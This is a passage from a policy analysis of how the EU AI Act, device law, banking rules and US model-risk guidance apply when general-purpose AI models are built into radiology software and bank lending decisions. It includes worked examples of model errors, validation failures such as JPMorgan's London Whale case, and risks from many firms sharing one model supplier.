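A computation limit makes sense for deciding who should document a model, but it is a poor guide to clinical risk. Fine-tuning on 3 billion tokens could make the model much better at spotting fluid around the lungs and worse at spotting broken ribs, while the law would still treat it as essentially the same model.

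The AI Act uses a different test for the device. A change is a "substantial modification" if it alters the software's intended purpose, or if the initial assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance with the high-risk requirements. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. Device law has its own rules on changes, so the firm has to check each change against both.

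| Change | Does the device maker become a model provider? | Does the AI Act require a new assessment of the device? |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider updates its model | No | Yes, if compliance is affected and nobody planned for the update |
| Device maker fine-tunes the model on a million X-rays | No | Yes, on the same conditions |
| Device maker switches to another company's model | No | Very likely, unless the original assessment covered the switch |
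| Device maker extends the software from X-rays to CT scans | No | Yes, because the intended purpose changes |

The exception for planned changes could be one of the most useful parts of the Act. The device maker might agree with its notified body to adopt a new version only if the software misses no more than 8% of serious findings on 2,000 unseen X-rays, and no more than 10% for any type of X-ray machine. The notified body would examine the plan once. Every later version would have to pass this test, and the firm would avoid a new round of paperwork each time.

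The plan should compare individual errors as well as totals. Suppose the old version misses 80 of 1,000 serious findings and the new one misses 70, with 40 missed by both. The new version has then fixed 40 old errors and introduced 30 new ones. If most of those 30 are collapsed lungs, which the old version almost never missed, radiologists who have learned to trust the drafts to catch them are more likely to miss one than before, even though the new version makes fewer errors overall.

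The device maker can run such a test only if it knows the model has changed. The code's transparency chapter commits signatories to keep their documents up to date and to retain old versions for ten years after the model's release, but not to warn device makers before a change. Until the written agreements become compulsory, a device maker that needs notice has to negotiate it.

An openly released model avoids this difficulty because the device maker can download one version and keep it. However, the device maker may not be entitled to documentation from anyone, and it has to fix the model's security problems itself.

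A forced change of model could also end the AI Act's exemption for software already on the market. If the model provider shuts down the old version in 2029, the device maker may have to switch to a new one, which could make the whole Act apply to its product. The lung cancer firm, by contrast, could choose when to retrain its model.

A firm may also become a model provider without modifying a model. Some developers do not allow customers to use their models in the EU. Under the Commission's guidelines, a device maker outside the EU that builds such a model into software and sells it in the EU counts as the model's provider. The device maker would then have to document training it did not carry out.

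### Who supervises each company

The AI Office supervises the model provider. A notified body assesses the device before sale, and national authorities supervise both the device after sale and the hospital. Data protection authorities also have a role, especially if the X-rays are sent to the model provider's servers.

The 2026 amendments strengthened the AI Office's control over AI systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group. The AI Office alone supervises these systems, such as a model provider's own chatbot, under the AI Act.

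The European Parliament and Council made exceptions, including one for AI systems related to the products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. If the model provider sold radiology software itself, the AI Office would supervise its model and a national authority would supervise its device. Supervision of the small firm's software would be divided the same way, so the division doesn't depend on who manufactures the device.

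The exception for regulated products keeps medical devices under the supervision of people who know them. It also keeps two regulators involved when one company controls all the evidence. But the exception may not cover AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office also has sole charge of those systems, and that part of the article does not include the exception. A diagnostic feature inside a very large search engine could therefore come under the AI Office.

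Finding a notified body qualified to assess this kind of AI is also difficult. Notified bodies state their competence using a list of codes. In Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, only one code appears under the heading for general-purpose and generative AI, and it covers generative systems that handle a single type of data. The radiology software takes in images and produces text, so it may belong under the code for emerging technologies, which also covers AI agents. Authorisation under such a broad code would be little evidence of a notified body's experience with radiology reports.

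Divided supervision matters most after something goes wrong. Suppose five companies in five countries build radiology products on the same model, and an update makes the model worse at describing collapsed lungs. Each country's authority receives two reports about one product, which could easily look like bad luck, but all ten reports would look like a pattern to someone who knew the products shared a model.

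The AI Office is well placed to notice that pattern, but it does not automatically receive the reports. Hospitals have to report serious incidents to the device maker and the national authority. A model provider has to report them to the AI Office only if its model has systemic risk, and it can report only the incidents it hears about. National authorities can obtain the model's documents through the AI Office, which gives them a reason to contact it. As in the Cruise case, the benefit of several supervisors will depend on how quickly they share information.

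### Replacing device checks with model checks

The model provider could sensibly do some of the work. If 20 firms build medical software on one model, it is wasteful for each of them to test whether outsiders can steal or tamper with the model, and most could not run that test anyway because the model runs on the provider's computers. One thorough test, with results that all 20 could use, would cost less and probably find more.

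That argument does not extend to clinical performance. In a hypothetical example, the radiology software has 100 defects that could harm patients. Thirty come from the general-purpose model and 70 from the device maker's fine-tuning, instructions to the model, image handling and the screen on which the radiologist reads the draft. Even a perfect check of the model would find only the 30. The real check would find fewer, because the duties on the most capable models focus on large-scale risks, and the basic duties on all models mainly require documents.

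Relying on one model-level check would also create a shared weakness. A hospital might use the radiology software to draft findings and a separate program to look for tumours, expecting each to catch what the other misses. If both use the same model, they may fail on the same images, in which case two separately certified products would give the hospital little more protection than one.

Device checks are therefore still necessary. The strongest case for reducing them is in security and in the general description of the model, which the device maker could cite instead of rewriting.

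### Relying on device law alone

The opposite claim, that the model provider's form would rarely change the result of the assessment, is harder to dismiss. A wrong report harms the patient whatever caused it, so a good enough test of the finished software would catch a fault in the model along with all the others. The notified body doesn't need to know how a model learned to recognise a broken rib if it can see that the software finds 95% of broken ribs. Device law, which already applies, requires this kind of evidence.

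This argument is right about common errors, but a test of any practical size can miss rare ones. If software makes no left-right mistakes on 1,000 X-rays, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%, or 300 mistakes a year at a hospital that takes 100,000 X-rays a year. Finding such an error takes either a much larger test or a hint about where to look. The model provider may have that hint, because it hears from customers in many fields and can examine the model directly.

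Device law also has limited reach over the model provider. It makes the manufacturer responsible for its suppliers, which works well for parts like screws, which the manufacturer can buy from several suppliers and inspect on arrival. A small software firm cannot inspect a model that runs on another company's servers, and its notified body may not be able to either. The AI Office can demand access to the model. Only a supervisor that looks across products can see that several devices share the same fault.

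Device law alone is therefore enough to catch many of the errors that matter, if someone tests the finished software on new images and repeats the test after each change. It is weaker on rare faults, unannounced updates and failures common to several products. The model-level rules could help with all three but currently do so only partly, because the documents that reach the device maker omit the most useful details and the right to a written agreement does not take effect for almost two years.

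The combined effect on patients is still unknown because the AI Act's duties for devices do not apply until August 2028. The duties on model providers already apply, so researchers can measure some things earlier. They could ask device makers how often model providers answered their questions within 14 days and whether the answers led to a change in the product. They could also keep a private set of X-rays and run the same software on it after every model update. If the software suddenly missed more findings after an update that the device maker had not noticed, that would be direct evidence of a gap between the two regimes.

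## A general-purpose AI model inside a bank's lending decision

The radiology firm needs a notified body's approval before it can sell its software. A bank that builds the same kind of model into its lending process will instead assess its own system under the AI Act, and the supervisors who already oversee the bank will usually enforce the Act as well.

Suppose a bank in the euro area offers personal loans online. Applicants upload payslips and bank statements. A general-purpose model run by another company reads them and picks out each applicant's income, rent and existing loan repayments. The bank's own scoring formula then estimates the chance of default, and the bank refuses anyone whose repayments would exceed 35% of income.

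One applicant takes home €2,400 a month, including a €600 allowance for night shifts. The applicant already repays €300 a month and the new loan would add €400, so repayments would take 29% of income. But the allowance is on a separate line of the payslip, and the model leaves it out. At an income of €1,800 the share is 39%, and the bank refuses the loan.

### Five sets of rules for one loan

| Rules | What they require for this loan | Usual enforcer | Applies from |
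|---|---|---|---|
| Banking law | Sound governance, and approval if the score feeds the bank's capital calculations | European Central Bank (ECB) or national bank supervisor | Already in force |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | A lawful basis for using the documents, and safeguards for automated decisions | Data protection authority | May 2018 |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Control over the model's provider as a technology supplier | Financial supervisors | January 2025 |
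| Consumer Credit Directive | A proper check that the borrower can repay, with human review on request if the check is automated | National authorities | November 2026 |
| AI Act | The high-risk requirements | Usually the financial supervisor | 2 December 2027 |

The model's provider also has its own duties to the AI Office and to the companies that build on the model.

Banking law is strictest when the bank uses the score to calculate its risk-weighted capital ratio. A score that understates the risk of default would then let the bank hold too little capital, so the supervisor has to approve the method in advance and the bank has to keep validating it. A score used only to decide who gets a loan doesn't need this approval.

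Under DORA, the bank must record the contract in a register, check whether it already depends too heavily on the same supplier, and plan how it could switch to another. Because lending is an important function, the contract must also let the bank and its supervisors inspect the supplier. Device law gives the radiology firm no comparable right. Even with the bank's inspection right, a supplier's security is easier to inspect than the data behind its model.

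Three of the five laws can entitle a refused applicant to an explanation. The GDPR restricts decisions made entirely by computer. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The Consumer Credit Directive adds a right to an explanation of an automated assessment. The AI Act's right to an explanation applies only where no other EU law provides one, so the bank can cover all three with one letter.

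The letter telling the applicant why the loan was refused could be the most useful check in the process. If it states that the bank assumed an income of €1,800, the applicant will know immediately if that figure is wrong. The bank's developers, validators and supervisors may all work from the same records, but the applicant knows the true figure independently. A letter that gives only "insufficient income" as the reason would not let the applicant catch such an error.

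### Fitting the AI Act into bank supervision

The AI Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness among its high-risk uses. It exempts some preparatory tasks, but not systems that profile people, and compiling a picture of someone's finances is probably profiling. The bank therefore probably couldn't claim the exemption by arguing that the model only prepares material for the formula. The status of older statistical formulas is less clear. Hogan Lovells warns in *AI regulation in financial services* that doubts about the Act's scope force financial institutions to make conservative assumptions.

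The bank built the lending system for its own use, so it is both the provider and the deployer under the EU AI Act. The Act relieves banks of some of the duties that come with these roles.

| AI Act duty | How it applies to the bank |
|---|---|
| Quality management system | Mostly counts as met if the bank complies with financial rules on internal governance |
| Monitoring the system as its deployer | Counts as met in the same way |
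| Technical documentation and logs | The bank keeps them with its existing financial records |
| Risk management | Applies, but the bank can combine it with its existing procedures |
| Data quality, bias checks, human oversight and accuracy | Apply in full |
| Assessment of effects on fundamental rights | Applies before first use, and can build on the GDPR's own impact assessment |

The quality-system shortcut does not cover managing the AI system's risks, monitoring it after launch or reporting serious incidents. The bank needs procedures for these even if its general governance is excellent.

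The national financial supervisor enforces the Act for AI used directly in financial services, although a country can choose another authority if it ensures coordination. National authorities must also pass on information that could matter to the ECB, which directly supervises the largest banks.

With two full assessments, the bank would keep one quality manual for its banking supervisor and another for an AI assessor, but both reviewers would read the same validation study, so its gaps would affect both assessments. The shortcuts avoid most of this repetition while keeping the requirements most likely to produce new evidence, such as the checks for bias.

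A drawback of giving enforcement to one supervisor is that bank supervisors mainly worry about loans that aren't repaid. Wrongly refusing a reliable night-shift worker costs the bank a little profit and doesn't threaten its survival. Some financial supervisors also protect consumers, and data protection authorities and equality bodies keep their own powers. But a cautious model that treats some groups unfairly may still look acceptable to an examiner who is checking whether the bank is sound.

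The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes detailed rules for EU banks, compared the AI Act with banking and payments law in 2025. It reported its findings in a letter to the European Commission, according to Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services*. The EBA found no significant contradictions and considered the laws complementary. It saw no immediate need to change its own guidelines, but expected that banks would need to do some work to combine the two frameworks.

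Hogan Lovells cautions that the two frameworks may not fit together seamlessly even if they don't contradict each other. The mapping also compares legal texts, so it can't show how well banks follow them. Linklaters reports that the ECB had found only a few examples of firms effectively applying data management standards and adapting them to AI models. The AI Act's shortcuts do not cover data quality, so the bank will still have to show that its test documents represent its applicants.

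The shortcuts also depend on who counts as a financial institution. Online lenders and credit agencies can affect borrowers as much as banks do, but financial governance rules may not apply to them in the same way. In the 2026 negotiations, Ireland asked for a separate definition and suggested a list of the relevant laws, according to the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026).

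The final amendments by the European Parliament and Council urge authorities to avoid overlaps and inconsistent interpretations when they enforce AI and sector laws. But the Commission's new power to switch off duplicate requirements covers only products such as medical devices, so the original shortcuts are still the main relief for banks. The amendments also delayed the high-risk duties for credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027. As with medical devices, systems launched before the new date will largely be exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly.

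### Independent validation in the United States

American regulators have instead relied mainly on guidance about model risk, the harm that results when a bank uses a faulty model or uses a sound one for the wrong purpose. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve issued this guidance as letter SR 11-7, jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The FDIC adopted it in 2017.

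The guidance called for "effective challenge", in which qualified people who did not build the model examine it critically and have enough authority to get it changed. A validation team would check the example bank's score in three ways:

- **Conceptual soundness.** The team would ask whether the design makes sense, for instance whether income from shift work should count in full.
- **Outcomes analysis.** It would compare predictions with results. If the score gave 1,000 borrowers a 4% chance of default, about 40 of them should default.
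- **Ongoing monitoring.** It would keep checking whether the score still worked as applicants, documents and economic conditions changed.

These validators work for the bank, so they are not fully independent. They may hesitate to block a profitable project, and they rely largely on what the developers give them. To address this, the guidance asked banks to give validators incentives, skills and influence, but all three are hard to see from outside the bank.

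### JPMorgan and the London Whale

A well-known validation failure happened less than a year after the guidance came out. Traders in JPMorgan's London office, one of whom became known as the London Whale, had built up huge positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The positions lost more than $6 billion in 2012.

The bank limited such positions partly by their value at risk, an estimate of how much they could lose on a bad day. In January 2012, the traders' positions helped push the bank past its overall limit. At the end of that month, the bank's model review group approved a new model that roughly halved the measured risk of the traders' unit. JPMorgan initially reported that the unit's average value at risk for the first quarter was $67 million. After returning to the old model in May, it corrected the figure to $129 million.

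A JPMorgan task force reported in January 2013 that the person who developed the new value-at-risk model had never built one before and had too little support. The model ran on spreadsheets, and staff copied data from one to another by hand. The reviewers noticed this and approved the model on the understanding that the traders' unit would automate the process, which it never finished doing. They also required only limited testing against past results and did not analyse the test results enough. The unit had pressed for a quick decision, which the task force thought might have made the reviewers more willing to overlook problems.

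To measure how much a rate had changed, the spreadsheet divided the change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, it gave 10/210, or 4.8%, when the correct answer was 10/105, or 9.5%. The error probably halved the measured volatility and so lowered the value at risk.

The model removed a warning while the positions were growing, though it did not cause the bad trades. A Senate subcommittee later found that the bank's reports to the OCC had mentioned both the breached limit and the new model, but that the OCC had not followed up at the time. A supervisor that reads the bank's own reports can overlook the same problems as the bank's reviewers.

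The bank had a separate review group, a formal approval process and federal guidance that already called for independent challenge. Recalculating one day's figures by a different method might have exposed the faulty formula. Requiring the unit to automate the model before using it would have kept the bank on the old model for longer. Both measures would have strengthened the existing validation without adding another layer.

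### What replaced SR 11-7

On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation, but it is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

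The 2011 guidance called for reviewing each model at least once a year, whereas the new guidance lets the timing depend on the model. It also lets a bank use a model before validating it if the business need is urgent and the bank takes extra care over the model's limits. Such care is hardest to insist on when traders are pressing for a decision, as they were at JPMorgan. In its memo *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell says the change gives banks more flexibility.

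The agencies also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The Equal Credit Opportunity Act still requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons.

The new guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which can take actions, because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. It covers other AI and traditional statistical models. If the example bank were American, the guidance would apply to its scoring formula but not to the general-purpose model that supplies the income figure. Validators of the formula should still examine the quality of its inputs, which would bring the general-purpose model partly under the guidance.

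In its April bulletin on the guidance, the OCC said the agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use generative and agentic AI. In November it issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners. The title follows an executive order that uses the term for artificial intelligence, so the framework covers ordinary AI too.

The framework supplements existing practices and explicitly covers credit decisions. The OCC tells examiners to judge a system by the consequences of failure rather than by its sophistication, and not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. For example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This approach also suits lending, where a wrong income figure does the same harm whether it comes from a neural network or a typing error.

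Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework creates no enforceable requirements. It distinguishes between a person who approves each output before the bank uses it and a person who monitors the system and can step in. Individual approval would suit refusals, but only if the reviewer opens the payslip, because a reviewer who sees only the extracted figure of €1,800 will agree with the refusal.

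The framework applies to banks that the OCC supervises. State supervisors published their own examination questions, document lists and risk tiers in September (Pape (2026), *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). A state-chartered bank could therefore answer the states' questions about its AI one year and face a Federal Reserve or FDIC examiner with a different approach the next. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), which represents lenders, had already complained that agencies interpreted and applied the older guidance inconsistently. Shared questions would reduce that inconsistency, but the bank would still have two examiners.

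### Testing a model from the outside

A bank has difficulty checking the conceptual soundness of another company's model because it doesn't know exactly what data the model was trained on and cannot trace how the model reached an answer. The Federal Reserve acknowledges in its guidance that suppliers may keep code, data and methods secret, but still expects banks to validate the models they buy. It allows more practical methods where theory is of little help, such as comparing one model's results with another's.

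Reading payslips suits outside testing fairly well because each payslip has a right answer. Suppose the bank runs the model on 2,000 old applications whose income its staff have verified, and the model misreads 3% of the payslips overall but 20% of those with shift allowances. The bank will see the higher error rate only if someone separates the groups, as with the tumours missed in men and women.

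A model from a second company could read the same documents, with a person checking every disagreement. If each model misread 3% of payslips independently, they would disagree on roughly 6% and both be wrong on about 0.1%. But models are often trained on similar data, so both may miss the same allowance and agree on €1,800.

Outcomes analysis has a serious limitation in lending. The bank's records will show which accepted applicants failed to repay, but not which refused applicants would have repaid. The bank could address this by having staff reread a random sample of refusals. If misread documents caused 5% of refusals, a sample of 60 would include at least one such case about 95% of the time.

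If the bank asks the model for a judgement, such as whether the applicant seems financially responsible, it has much less to test the answer against. It can't check that judgement against a payslip, and loan results take months or years to arrive. Validation would be far easier if the bank used the general-purpose model only for facts that people can check, and made the judgement with a formula it understands. The bank would still have to repeat the tests each time the provider updated the model.

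### Many banks with the same few suppliers

The EBA's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) reports that 92% of EU banks were deploying AI and the other 8% were testing or discussing it. These figures cover every kind of AI, including older fraud-detection tools, so they don't show how many banks use general-purpose models for lending.

In November 2026 the ECB published Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the study found that relying on a few AI providers could amplify risks across the financial system, even if firms use the technology for different tasks. Credit scoring was among the growing uses of AI.

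For borrowers, the danger is that every bank makes the same mistake. Suppose an applicant tries three banks, each of which misreads 3% of payslips. If their errors were independent, all three would misread the same applicant's payslip about three times in 100,000. If they all used the same model in the same way, they could all misread it 3,000 times in 100,000. Each bank could pass its own validation with a 97% success rate while thousands of people were unable to borrow from any of them.

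A supplier's failure could also stop many banks from lending at once. DORA requires each bank to plan for this, but a plan to switch to a rival is less useful if every other bank is switching to it on the same day. Having staff read the documents would be slower but would not depend on the suppliers.

Supervisors have become more worried about such dependence. In October 2026, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that the Federal Reserve and two other American regulators were questioning banks about their use of advanced models, including whether the banks relied on Chinese technology and could control increasingly autonomous systems. They also reported that the ECB and the Bank of England were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. The report relies on unnamed sources.

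The ECB's latest annual review found cyber and technology deficiencies at 92% of the lenders it assessed, and nearly three-quarters received poor scores (Walker (2026), in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*). The review covers technology in general, and closer scrutiny may have uncovered old weaknesses, but the results give little reason to assume that a bank's existing governance will handle a new kind of supplier well.

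DORA lets European authorities directly oversee technology companies that are critical to the financial system. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. It did not include OpenAI or Anthropic, although banks can use some of their models through listed cloud providers. Overseeing the cloud service should help keep a model available and secure, but it will not detect errors such as the model misreading payslips.

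If the registers that banks keep under DORA record the model behind each service, a financial supervisor could see which banks use the same model for lending. That supervisor will usually enforce the AI Act too, so it could give those banks the same payslips and compare their errors. No bank could run this test alone, and it would add little paperwork.
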